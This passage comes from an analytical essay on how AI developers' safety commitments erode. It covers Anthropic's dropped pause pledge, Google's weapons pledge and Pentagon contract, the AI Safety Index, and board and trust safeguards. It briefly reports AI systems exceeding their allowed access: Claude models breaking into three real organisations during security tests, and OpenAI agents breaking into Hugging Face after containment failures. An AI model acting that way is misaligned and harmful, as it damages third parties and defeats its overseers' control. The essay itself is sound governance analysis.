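Mrinank Sharma, who led a team researching safeguards, resigned on 9 February 2026, about two weeks before version 3.0 of the RSP. In a public letter he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was, for himself and for the organisation, to let values govern actions under pressure. He also wrote that he wanted to spend time on poetry. He didn't mention the RSP or describe a decision he had opposed.

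Some observers linked his resignation to the end of the pledge. They may be right, since someone in his position could easily have known about the rewrite. But this is their inference, and the letter would read the same if he had been unhappy about something else.

NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, another researcher, left in September 2026, before his shares had vested, and warned that AI could kill everyone. Giving up the shares makes his warning more credible. The warning shows what he feared about the technology, but his departure would be evidence of conflict-driven drift only if he had tried to keep a particular commitment and management had overruled him.

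Karnofsky and other staff have defended the changes. Karnofsky helped design the earlier policy and publicly explained its replacement. Nothing he has written suggests that he lost an argument over the change, though he may have.

The formal procedure for changing the policy also reveals little about internal disagreement. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. So the executives who would have to enforce a pause also propose the rules about pausing. According to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, Kaplan took over as Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. The policy doesn't require the company to publish how directors voted, so the public document could be the same whether the board was unanimous or bitterly divided.

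Silence from current and former employees is slightly more informative at Anthropic than at some other companies, because Anthropic has promised since 2024 not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns. If there was a long fight over the pledge, those who lost should be able to describe it. They may still have reasons to stay quiet, such as friendship, owning shares in the company, or hoping to persuade former colleagues in private.

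### Funding dates and the November listing

Anthropic announced a $30 billion funding round on 12 February 2026, and version 3.0 took effect 12 days later. Critics can reasonably find that suspicious, but other versions also came close to large investments:

| Version | Nearest large investment | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Amazon announces up to $4 billion | 6 days |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Amazon announces another $4 billion | 38 days |
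| 2.1, March 2025 | Anthropic raises $3.5 billion | 28 days |
| 2.2, May 2025 | The same $3.5 billion round | 72 days |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic raises $30 billion | 12 days |

Four of the five fall within two months of an investment, but a company that raises money this often will nearly always have a funding round near any policy change. The closest to an investment is version 1.0, which created the pledge to pause. If this timing showed that investors had dictated the policy, they would have to have demanded both the pledge and its removal.

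The October 2026 share prospectus came about eight months after version 3.0 and three months after version 3.4. A company preparing to list has a reason to remove a promise that could force it to stop developing its main product, but also a reason to describe its policy accurately to investors. Neither reason shows that the listing caused the change.

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. The shares opened at $111.50 (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*) and closed the first day just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Managers who delay a model will now quickly see from the share price what investors think of the delay. It is too early to know whether this will affect the policy, since version 3.4 predates the listing.

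The lost clause about money may matter. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and Hindustan Times puts its proceeds from the listing at about $79.4 billion. Together these come to $211.2 billion, about three times the first year's payments.

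So Anthropic could probably afford to pause training for several months, especially as it would still earn money from its existing models. The listing also makes a short pause easier. A pause of several years would be harder to afford, because more than $825 billion of the commitments fall due after the first year. In 2023 the company promised to arrange its finances around the possibility of stopping, but it has since signed contracts that make sense only if it keeps growing.

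The listing also gave more of Anthropic's suppliers a stake in that growth. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, which make chips or sell computing capacity, bought $26 billion of shares in a separate placement. These companies profit when Anthropic buys more computing power and when its share price rises, so they come close to being superstakeholders. The placement came after Anthropic dropped its pledge, so it can't explain that decision, but it may make the pledge harder to restore.

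At the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as safety requires and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." The written policy is weaker because it commits Anthropic to a delay only when competitors are well behind or all behaving safely. Anthropic could remove the difference by writing his words into the policy.

### Commitments kept or added at a cost

Anthropic has withstood political pressure at least once. Moran notes its 2026 clash with the Pentagon over military use of Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The government then moved to stop using Anthropic's products and declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

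The dispute peaked in the same week as version 3.0, when the same leaders kept two limits against a powerful customer and dropped a much broader limit on themselves. The two decisions may be consistent. A company that bans a particular use loses some customers, while one that pauses training could lose its position in the industry. The bans were also specific enough for everyone to see whether Anthropic had kept them. Its refusal is good evidence that it will accept losses to keep some commitments, but weak evidence about how it would treat a promise that threatened its growth.

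In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August, it reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused the riskier kinds of trial-and-error training for several weeks. Neither of the policy's two promises to delay clearly required these pauses. Anthropic did more than its written rules required, whereas a company in gradual drift usually does less. However, the pauses were partial and followed incidents that would have alarmed almost anyone.

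In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that even one or two extra years before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. He also committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, without waiting for competitors to agree. OpenAI soon promised to do the same. This is in tension with the argument in version 3.0, because a promise that Anthropic made alone led a rival to match it. Letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing, so the example doesn't prove that rivals would copy a pause, but it does suggest that Anthropic underestimated what it could achieve by going first. The value of this commitment will depend on how much the evaluators see and whether they can publish what they find.

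### Applying the tests

The promise to define the next level lost its deadline and then disappeared, so gradual drift passes its hoop test for that promise. Drift partly passes for the pledge to pause. The exception for competitors covered a rogue state in 2023 and any unsafe rival in 2024, and by 2026 competition had become a general reason not to promise a pause. But the last step was much larger than the others, and people who had come to see a weaker standard as normal wouldn't have needed to write a long public defence of it.

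Conflict-driven drift hasn't passed its hoop test, because there is no public evidence that anyone with a say over the policy opposed the change before it took effect. Sharma's letter and the funding round are straw-in-the-wind evidence, too weak to confirm the explanation or rule it out. On present evidence, the company's leaders probably ended the pledge quickly and openly, without a sustained fight, after earlier edits had made this easier. They gave competition as the reason.

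Drafts of version 3.0 could overturn this conclusion. If they showed that the safety staff had restored the pledge and executives had removed it again, or that an investor had asked for its removal, conflict would become the better explanation. A lawsuit might make such documents public. According to Moran, a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm.

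Anthropic could also show that the change was a justified revision if it had evidence from before February 2026 that pausing unilaterally would have increased the danger, such as an internal study of how its competitors were likely to respond. The change would look unjustified if one of its models had crossed the old threshold for automating research but not the new one, and Anthropic had released it without the protections the old policy required. An outside evaluator with access to the test results could check this without access to internal emails.

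## Do other developers show the same patterns, or is competition the cause?

Anthropic cited competition as its reason for dropping the pledge to pause. If that is right, developers with other kinds of owners should have weakened their promises too, and several have. Google can fund its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, from the profits of its other businesses, and Meta, which owns Facebook, can do the same. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, also controls most of its shareholder votes. Neither company depends on funding rounds the way OpenAI and Anthropic have. Investors' power over companies founded for a mission therefore can't be the whole explanation.

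Google and Meta also have shareholders who expect a profit, so this comparison only separates companies that need to raise money from companies that don't. It can't show what a developer with no commercial owners would have done.

### DeepMind's failed bid for independence

When Google bought DeepMind, then a London start-up, in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board. Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, had pressed for such a board harder than its other leaders, according to *Book review*, a discussion of Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, reports that DeepMind's managers later negotiated with Google over a partial spin-off and a legal structure that nonprofit groups use. Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in April 2021, leaving an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives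 to review DeepMind's work.

Alphabet won this dispute, but the result is hard to call erosion because Google had not publicly promised DeepMind independence. Google also never published the terms of the 2014 board, so outsiders can't measure how far the later board fell short of them. The episode does suggest that an owner can get its way more easily than an investor, because Alphabet could simply refuse, without having to threaten to withhold money as an investor would.

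### A protest that won a pledge

In 2018 Google's staff objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that thousands signed a petition, several resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Google also published AI principles, which EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) describes as a response to the outcry. In them, Google said it would not pursue weapons, surveillance that violated international norms, technologies likely to cause overall harm, or uses that broke international law or human rights.

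This open conflict strengthened a commitment. The staff had no formal power over the contract, but they made it more trouble than it was worth.

The Maven protests may also have made the next protest harder. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google afterwards cracked down on internal communication, closing many mailing lists and its internal social network. She also thought layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry had weakened workers' bargaining power.

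*Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) reports that all four items were still on Google's website on 30 January 2025. Google removed them on 4 February. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) notes that this was weeks after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended President Trump's inauguration.

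Google explained the deletion by saying that "democracies should lead in AI development" (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*). That is a respectable reason to work with democratic armies, but it doesn't explain why Google also had to drop its limit on surveillance, or why it couldn't keep the pledge and add an exception for democratic governments. The deletion counts as erosion because the dangers remained and Google replaced the pledge with vaguer language.

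Little evidence suggests that staff fought the deletion before it happened. Truthout's *Google Drops Pledge to Not Use AI to Develop Weapons, Surveillance Technologies* (2025) cites one worker who described a widespread feeling that Google should stay out of war, and Tech.co's *Google Goes Back on Promise to Not Use AI in Weapons* reports that employees were alarmed. Both articles describe reactions to the news, and most staff probably had no chance to object earlier.

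On present evidence, the 2025 change fits neither pattern well. Google made it in one edit, which doesn't look like gradual drift, and without a known dispute. It may still have been the last step of a slower change. In 2021 Google signed a cloud contract with Israel, Project Nimbus, which staff also criticised. A dated list of Google's military work between 2018 and 2025 would show whether the company had moved away from the pledge in practice before it changed the text.

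### The fight over the Pentagon contract

Google staff did oppose the next step, a deal for classified military work. On 27 April 2026 more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Pichai to refuse it, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Google signed anyway, and let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for "any lawful purpose". Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal.

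Under the contract, the models are "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without proper human control. Experts told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Google would also find a breach hard to detect. As The Next Web explains, the models run on a network cut off from Google's systems, so Google can't see the prompts or responses.

Several objectors then resigned, citing the contract. According to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*, Turner resigned in June and wrote that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign. Andreas Kirsch, another researcher, resigned in October because he thought Google's oversight was too weak for classified work. Sofia Liguori, an engineer, left later that month. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, stresses that her concern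 was current military contracts and not a speculative AI apocalypse. Google responded that it reviews such contracts consistently and protects staff who raise concerns, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*, which cites the BBC.

This is the clearest recent case of a sustained dispute at Google that managers won. People opposed the contract before it took effect, argued about the contract itself, and left because of it. But they had no written pledge to defend, because Google had deleted it almost fifteen months earlier. Management could therefore sign the contract without openly breaking the promise that the 2018 protest had won. The quiet deletion made the later dispute easier for managers to win, much as years of accepted damage had weakened the engineers' case before Challenger.

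Unionised staff at DeepMind are still trying to get the old pledge back, along with an independent ethics body and the right to refuse work on moral grounds. In May, members of the Communication Workers Union there voted 98% in favour of seeking recognition (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). After talks with the company failed, two unions applied on 12 November to the British committee that can order a ballot (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*). Google said it had listened to both supporters and opponents of the union and acted in good faith. On 1 December the vote was still to come (Steinhorn, 2026, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*).

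### xAI gives up its legal form

Musk founded xAI in 2023 and registered it in Nevada as a public benefit corporation. According to The Decoder, that status required xAI to have an outsider assess its social impact every year and to publish a report. xAI gave up the status in May 2024, during Musk's legal fight with OpenAI, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*.

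There is no public evidence that anyone at xAI resisted the change or that an investor asked for it, so it belongs with the fast, uncontested changes. A founder who controls his company can end a commitment without overcoming opposition, and he can do it before the company has developed habits that could gradually weaken.

### The 2026 AI Safety Index

The broadest comparison of developers is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute's staff collected company documents, test results, press reports and answers to a survey that five companies completed, then grouped this evidence under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in the areas they knew, weighting the indicators as they thought best, and the institute averaged the grades.

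| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Grade for its safety framework | Overall grade in winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D |
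| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | Not graded |

OpenAI's apparent fall may be no more than rounding, since the index's own text gives it a C+.

These grades measure how much safety work a company can show, not whether its promises have eroded. DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have published no safety framework, so they had few commitments to weaken. Anthropic came first even though the panel criticised it for retreating.

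Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. One reviewer wrote that Google had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that OpenAI's framework allowed it to relax its requirements depending on what competitors did. Between 2024 and 2026, all four also moved away from earlier bans on military use.

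Some practices improved over the same period. Google extended its framework to models that manipulate people and to models it uses only internally. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a framework with more detail on how it identifies threats, including the loss of human control over a model. But Meta also narrowed the range of risks the framework covers, kept its thresholds secret and gave the board no power over releases. Anthropic similarly described dangers better in version 3.0 of its policy while promising less about what it would do.

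xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. It has published a framework, but the reviewers found no procedure linking a breach of its thresholds to a decision about release. That fits its earlier choice to exempt a coding model from its honesty rule. Part of the fall may reflect silence, because xAI failed to return the survey for the first time since the index began.

The index deserves some caution. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several members of its panel share its worries. Companies score points on one indicator for answering the institute's own survey, and on another for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence for now. The grades are judgements, and a one-step change could come from the new panel member or the two new indicators. Mistral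 complained to Axios that the approach penalises open models, whose customers add their own safety controls. This may explain some of Mistral's poor test results, but the company could still have published a framework.

The claim about pause pledges depends less on the panel's judgment than the grades do, because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new documents. The evidence on OpenAI also ends before July 2026, and the company later paused training and cancelled a release.

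### What competition predicts

Competition and government pressure would push every developer in the same direction, whoever owns it. Some predictions follow from this explanation but not from the two drift patterns.

| What to look at | If outside pressure is the cause | If drift inside the company is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Which companies change | All those facing the same rivals or the same large customer | Those with a history of small exceptions, or with a recent fight |
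| Timing | Soon after a rival's launch or a government's demand | In step with the company's own releases, disputes and departures |
| Wording | Exceptions that depend on what rivals do | Permission for whatever had become normal or inconvenient inside |
| If the pressure ends | Companies restore the commitment | The weaker standard stays until someone inside fights to raise it |

The record fits the first and third rows fairly well. Four companies with different owners weakened the same kind of pledge, and at least two of them mention competitors in the text.

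There is also direct evidence that rivals influenced decisions. According to *Book review*, OpenAI released ChatGPT hastily in 2022 because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. Mallaby concludes that the incentives to move gradually collapsed once consumers took to ChatGPT. Five months later, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told him, "This is wartime." If the story about the rumour is right, a mistaken belief about a rival can be enough to make a company abandon caution.

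The evidence on timing is weaker. Anthropic widened its exception for competitors in October 2024 and OpenAI's current framework dates from April 2025, but Anthropic didn't end its pledge until February 2026. The index gives no dates for the changes at Google and Meta. A common pressure could produce changes spread over more than a year, but rivals had launches in almost every month of that period, so a launch shortly before a change is weak evidence that it caused the change.

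The last row would best distinguish the explanations, but nobody has been able to test it yet. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Hassabis has said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that all of them require companies in several countries to stop together under terms that others can verify, and none has offered to go first. We would expect this if competition were the cause. But a company that never intended to pause could say the same thing, because the condition is so unlikely to be met. If a verifiable agreement were reached, we could see which companies meant what they said.

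### Pressure from governments

Government pressure is easier to see than competition, because the Pentagon specifically demanded that AI companies allow any lawful use of their models. OpenAI signed a deal within hours of the government blacklisting Anthropic for refusing, according to The Next Web. xAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms.

OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's limits, and its own contract stated limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The contract still caused staff protests, a customer boycott and at least one senior resignation. Altman apologised for looking "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of the contract.

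Google's later contract attracted less attention and seems to have been weaker. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's terms appeared to include some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance, while Google's did not. He also read Google's terms as requiring it to remove technical safeguards that blocked lawful uses. The comparison is uncertain because OpenAI has published only a small part of its contract. If it is right, the standard fell from one company to the next, with Anthropic refusing the terms, OpenAI accepting them with some limits, and Google accepting them with limits that have little effect. A Google researcher suspected that the company was hoping people had moved on and would see such deals as "the new normal". Standards can erode gradually across an industry in this way even if each company makes only one decision.

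Anthropic refused the same demand, so the pressure alone didn't determine how companies responded. It also can't explain the changes to pause pledges, since there is no evidence that the Pentagon asked for those. Governments have also pushed companies to do more on safety. The Future of Life Institute links the fuller safety frameworks at five companies to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. Those laws mostly require companies to publish and follow a framework, while competition puts companies that pause at a disadvantage. Together, the two pressures would lead to longer frameworks with weaker promises to stop, which is roughly what has happened.

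### How outside pressure works through people inside

Competition can cause a change in a safety policy while one of the drift patterns describes how the change happened. Somebody at the company still has to decide that a rival's launch justifies a shorter test, and other people have to accept the decision or lose an argument about it.

In gradual drift, a company may make its first exception to a safety commitment, such as shortening a test, because of a rival's launch. The shorter test may remain even if the rival later slows down.

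Competition gives managers a better argument against staff who object to a project. In 2018, Google lost one contract by giving up Project Maven. By 2026, its managers could say that rivals had signed the same terms and that refusing might get the company banned from all defence work. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff leverage had always meant "making the cost to continue these controversial projects high enough". A protest as large as the one in 2018 might not have succeeded in 2026, and the 2026 protest was smaller, with around a thousand signatures at most by early May.

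Evidence that competition mattered doesn't rule out either gradual or conflict-driven erosion. Process tracing could help separate these explanations by showing whether anyone mentioned a rival when the company made the decision, or only when it explained the decision afterwards. Executives have a reason to blame competitors in public, because doing so makes their choice look necessary.

### What so few companies can show

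Google dropped its weapons pledge without needing to raise money from anyone. This one case is enough to show that commitments can weaken without new investors, but a handful of companies is too small a sample to show how often this happens or how much of the weakening each cause explains.

Even the fact that all four companies weakened their pledges to pause is hard to interpret. Suppose each had a 50% chance of doing so within two years, independently of the others. All four would then weaken their pledges about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), so a common cause would look likely. If the chance were 80%, all four would do so 41% of the time, and the evidence for a common cause would be much weaker. Nobody knows the right figure, because companies have been making these pledges for only a few years.

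The companies also influence one another, since staff move between them and read each other's policies. OpenAI may have made its safeguards depend on what competitors do because it faced the same competition as Anthropic, or because Anthropic had already made such a clause respectable.

A better test would compare promises that could slow a company down with promises that would not, at the same company. Competition should weaken a promise to pause, which can make a company fall behind its rivals, but it gives little reason to weaken a complaints procedure for staff. Gradual drift should weaken both, since people can get used to ignoring any rule. On the whole, companies have weakened the promises that could slow them down more than the others. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause and improved its protection for staff who complain, and Google kept what the index calls strong watermarking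 of AI-generated content while retreating from its commitment to pause. This pattern favours competition as the cause, although investors pressing for profit would also have targeted the promises that could slow a company down first. xAI is an exception, because it gave up its duty to undergo an annual outside assessment within about a year of the company's founding, although the assessment would hardly have slowed it down.

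## Which safeguards work against which pattern?

A safeguard stops a company from weakening a safety commitment only if someone notices the erosion, decides to act and prevails. A board that can dismiss the chief executive has strong leverage in an open conflict. But that power doesn't help when a safety test shrinks from 30 days to six over ten releases, because no director sees a reason to use it.

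Suppose a board notices a weakening commitment 90% of the time in an open conflict, because somebody usually brings the dispute to it, but only 10% of the time in gradual drift. Suppose also that it confronts management half the time when it notices, and wins 60% of those confrontations. The board would then save the commitment in 27% of open conflicts and 3% of cases of gradual drift.

| | Gradual drift | Open fight |
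|---|---|---|
| The board as described | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 3% | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 27% |
| A board that always wins | 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 5% | 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 = 45% |
| A board whose outside auditor raises its chance of noticing gradual drift to 80% | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 24% | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 27% |

The figures are invented, but they illustrate why identifying the right pattern matters. Extra legal power helps a good deal in a conflict but hardly at all against gradual erosion, while the audit helps only against gradual erosion. Most of the safeguards in OpenAI's and Anthropic's corporate structures add legal power.

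### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

Only OpenAI's foundation can appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, but so can a two-thirds vote of the shareholders, according to Not For Private Gain's analysis of the October 2025 restructuring. The other shareholders may remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. They owned 74% of the company at the time, so if the foundation's shares count in such a vote and it opposes the removal, holders of about 90% of the other shares would have to vote in favor. That would be difficult, but the possibility may still make directors careful about annoying investors.

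Nothing obliges the foundation to use its power, and all but one of the foundation directors who would have to dismiss the company's directors are company directors themselves. The attorneys general of California and Delaware tried to reduce this problem. One of the 20 concessions they obtained requires OpenAI to appoint, within a year of the restructuring, a second director who serves only on the foundation's board. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) found that OpenAI had not yet done so. OpenAI had added two people to both boards, each of whom runs a significant OpenAI customer.

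The foundation's safety and security committee has a more useful power. It can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board. The committee reviews models before release, so it doesn't have to wait for a complaint, and Kolter testified that it had formally delayed two of them.

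The September assessment raises doubts about how much the committee can find out. Its members are part-time, and there is no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help them, although it has hired staff for its grant-making. The foundation had no chief executive. Outsiders don't know whether anyone told the committee about OpenAI's earlier containment failures before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. A committee that mainly approves releases could easily miss problems in a model that is still being tested.

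When OpenAI's directors make safety and security decisions, they must consider only the mission, not investors' returns. In a conflict over whether to launch a product, this duty removes the argument that the law obliges them to launch. It helps less against gradual erosion, because directors must first recognise that a decision is about safety, and a shortened safety test may reach them as a change to a product schedule. The duty also doesn't explicitly cover lobbying, and OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security".

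Directors can also obey this duty sincerely and still approve every release. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, describes a Silicon Valley bubble in which people truly believe their work is good for humanity. Someone who believes that will usually think launching serves the mission.

The attorneys general, who are independent of the company, can enforce these terms. OpenAI's senior executives must be available to meet with their offices every quarter, and members of a foundation committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice of any transaction that would narrow the foundation's rights over the company, and they can hire experts at OpenAI's expense to evaluate the transaction. If the foundation's directors allow the release of a dangerous model for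 commercial reasons, the attorneys general can intervene.

The regular meetings may be OpenAI's best structural protection against gradual drift, since they take place whether or not anyone has raised an alarm. The company must also publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission, with the first due soon after the September assessment. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to give specific figures for the committee's money and staff, so that outsiders can compare them from year to year.

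Other terms are weaker than they look. OpenAI had to adopt its Charter, which includes a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. But the promise isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation, so it isn't legally binding. The foundation will also receive extra shares if OpenAI's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could bias the safety committee towards speed. Such a bias could grow without anyone pressuring the committee.

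### Goldblatt's wrong triggers

Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA argues in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* (2026) that OpenAI's structure creates real friction but "fires on the wrong triggers", according to the abstract on LexBlog. Delaware designed the public benefit corporation for ordinary companies that wanted to add a public purpose, so it legally protects directors who give up some profit for the public's sake. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so the same protection now covers directors who give up some of the mission for profit.

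Goldblatt identifies two further problems. First, Delaware lets a company exempt its directors from damages for careless decisions, which shields the decisions that a mission-controlled company most needs to police. Second, a benefit to all of humanity is so diffuse that nobody has a benchmark for testing whether directors balanced it properly against profit.

The balancing problem is more serious for budgets and launch dates than for safety decisions, because OpenAI's directors have no profit interest to balance in safety decisions. Budgets and launch dates can gradually weaken a safety commitment even when no one classes them as safety decisions.

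Goldblatt thinks that even a stricter law would miss sustained commercial pressure that never reaches a formal checkpoint, which is a good description of gradual drift. He thinks it would also fail against a government that a company cannot resist, and against an executive who bypasses the formal process. His test case is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026. Anthropic resisted the government's demands, while OpenAI, which had a more elaborate structure, did not visibly resist. Goldblatt concludes that the leaders' conviction made the difference.

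Two companies provide little evidence, and Anthropic already had specific bans to defend. Structure may also have played a part, since a chief executive can act on his convictions only while his board keeps him. But gradual drift changes what people believe is acceptable, so if Goldblatt is right, a company that relies on its leaders' convictions has little protection left if their views shift.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

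Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust to make directors accountable at "key junctures", when their decisions could have consequences far beyond the company. This design is less suited to gradual drift, which has no such juncture.

At first the trust could elect one of five directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that this would rise to two and then three as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones. By October 2026 the trust had the right to elect four of seven, but one of those seats had been empty since May, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. If the trust's three directors had disagreed with the other three, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would normally have broken the tie. The trust could have restored its majority by appointing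 one person, so this safeguard can weaken without anyone attacking it if the trust leaves its own seats empty.

The cover page of Anthropic's share filing confirms the basic division of power:

| Share class | Who holds it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Generally, electing and removing a majority of the board |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes, including elections for the other directors |
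| A | Public investors, among others | One vote per share |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | No vote, except where the law requires one |

Only the A and N shares carry a financial interest. The E, F and T shares exist to allocate votes.

The trust's powers beyond choosing directors are less clear. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that it can block important decisions. This power is probably indirect, since loops finds that the trust gets advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, and can then respond through its directors. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that the filing gives the trustees no authority over daily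 management or strategy. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that they cannot dismiss Amodei themselves. To stop a test from shrinking, trustees would have to hear about it, then persuade or replace directors, who would then have to overrule management.

Trustees may do nothing if nobody can sue them, so it also matters who can. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes an account by Morley and colleagues, written before the listing, in which the company can enforce the trust, as can groups of stockholders with a large enough stake held for long enough. Either might sue trustees for being too strict, but neither has much reason to sue them for doing too little. OpenAI's foundation, by contrast, is a charity, so public officials can hold it to its purpose.

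The same account describes a "failsafe" that let a supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Loops found no such mechanism in the certificate of incorporation, so it was presumably in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that the founders can overrule the trust if employees join them. This is a weakness, because the trust is supposed to check founders and employees who own shares, among others. But if employees' consent is necessary, removing the trust would at least require an open contest in which safety-minded staff could vote.

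The founders' 50.1% protects the company well against outside investors, but only while a majority of the founders agree. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the special share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Popular AI reports that if no majority agrees, the special share's votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders. Seven founders voting yes or no will always produce a majority, but if one leaves, the other six could split evenly over a safety question, and the Class A shareholders would decide it. The 50.1% also offers no protection if the founders' own standards weaken together.

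The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic has a safety and risk committee made up of directors Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. According to Loops, the trust chose both. If the committee regularly receives test schedules and compares them with earlier ones, it could do more against gradual drift than the power to replace the whole board.

### The dispute at Ben & Jerry's

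Most critics expect guardians of this kind to do too little, but Fried and Reiter (2026) argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that these guardians may also do too much. "Ben & Jerry's risk" is the risk that people who can override investors, and who answer to nobody, will both harm the investors and defeat their own mission.

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board. Nine of the 11 directors chose their own successors. They had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways they reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's integrity. Unilever controlled finances and operations and appointed the chief executive.

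For two decades, Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's board settled their disputes in private. The board says it persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Vermont in 2008. Then in July 2021, over Unilever's objections, the board decided to announce that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. The directors objected to sales in Israeli-controlled territories outside Israel's 1967 borders. The chief executive added a sentence to the announcement promising that the company would stay in Israel under a different arrangement, and the board sent NBC a separate statement.

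Several American states sold their Unilever securities, and the board and Unilever went to court. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, including in the territories. Unilever spun off its ice cream businesses in 2025. That December, Ben & Jerry's ousted the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, when it set new term limits, and most of the independent directors have since left.

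The directors' dispute with Unilever closely fits conflict-driven drift. It lasted for years, Unilever prevailed, and the opposition largely disappeared afterwards. The directors had a written power over licensing but still lost, because Unilever controlled the operations and achieved the same result another way. A committee that can halt the release of an AI model has a similar weakness if the company can keep using the model internally.

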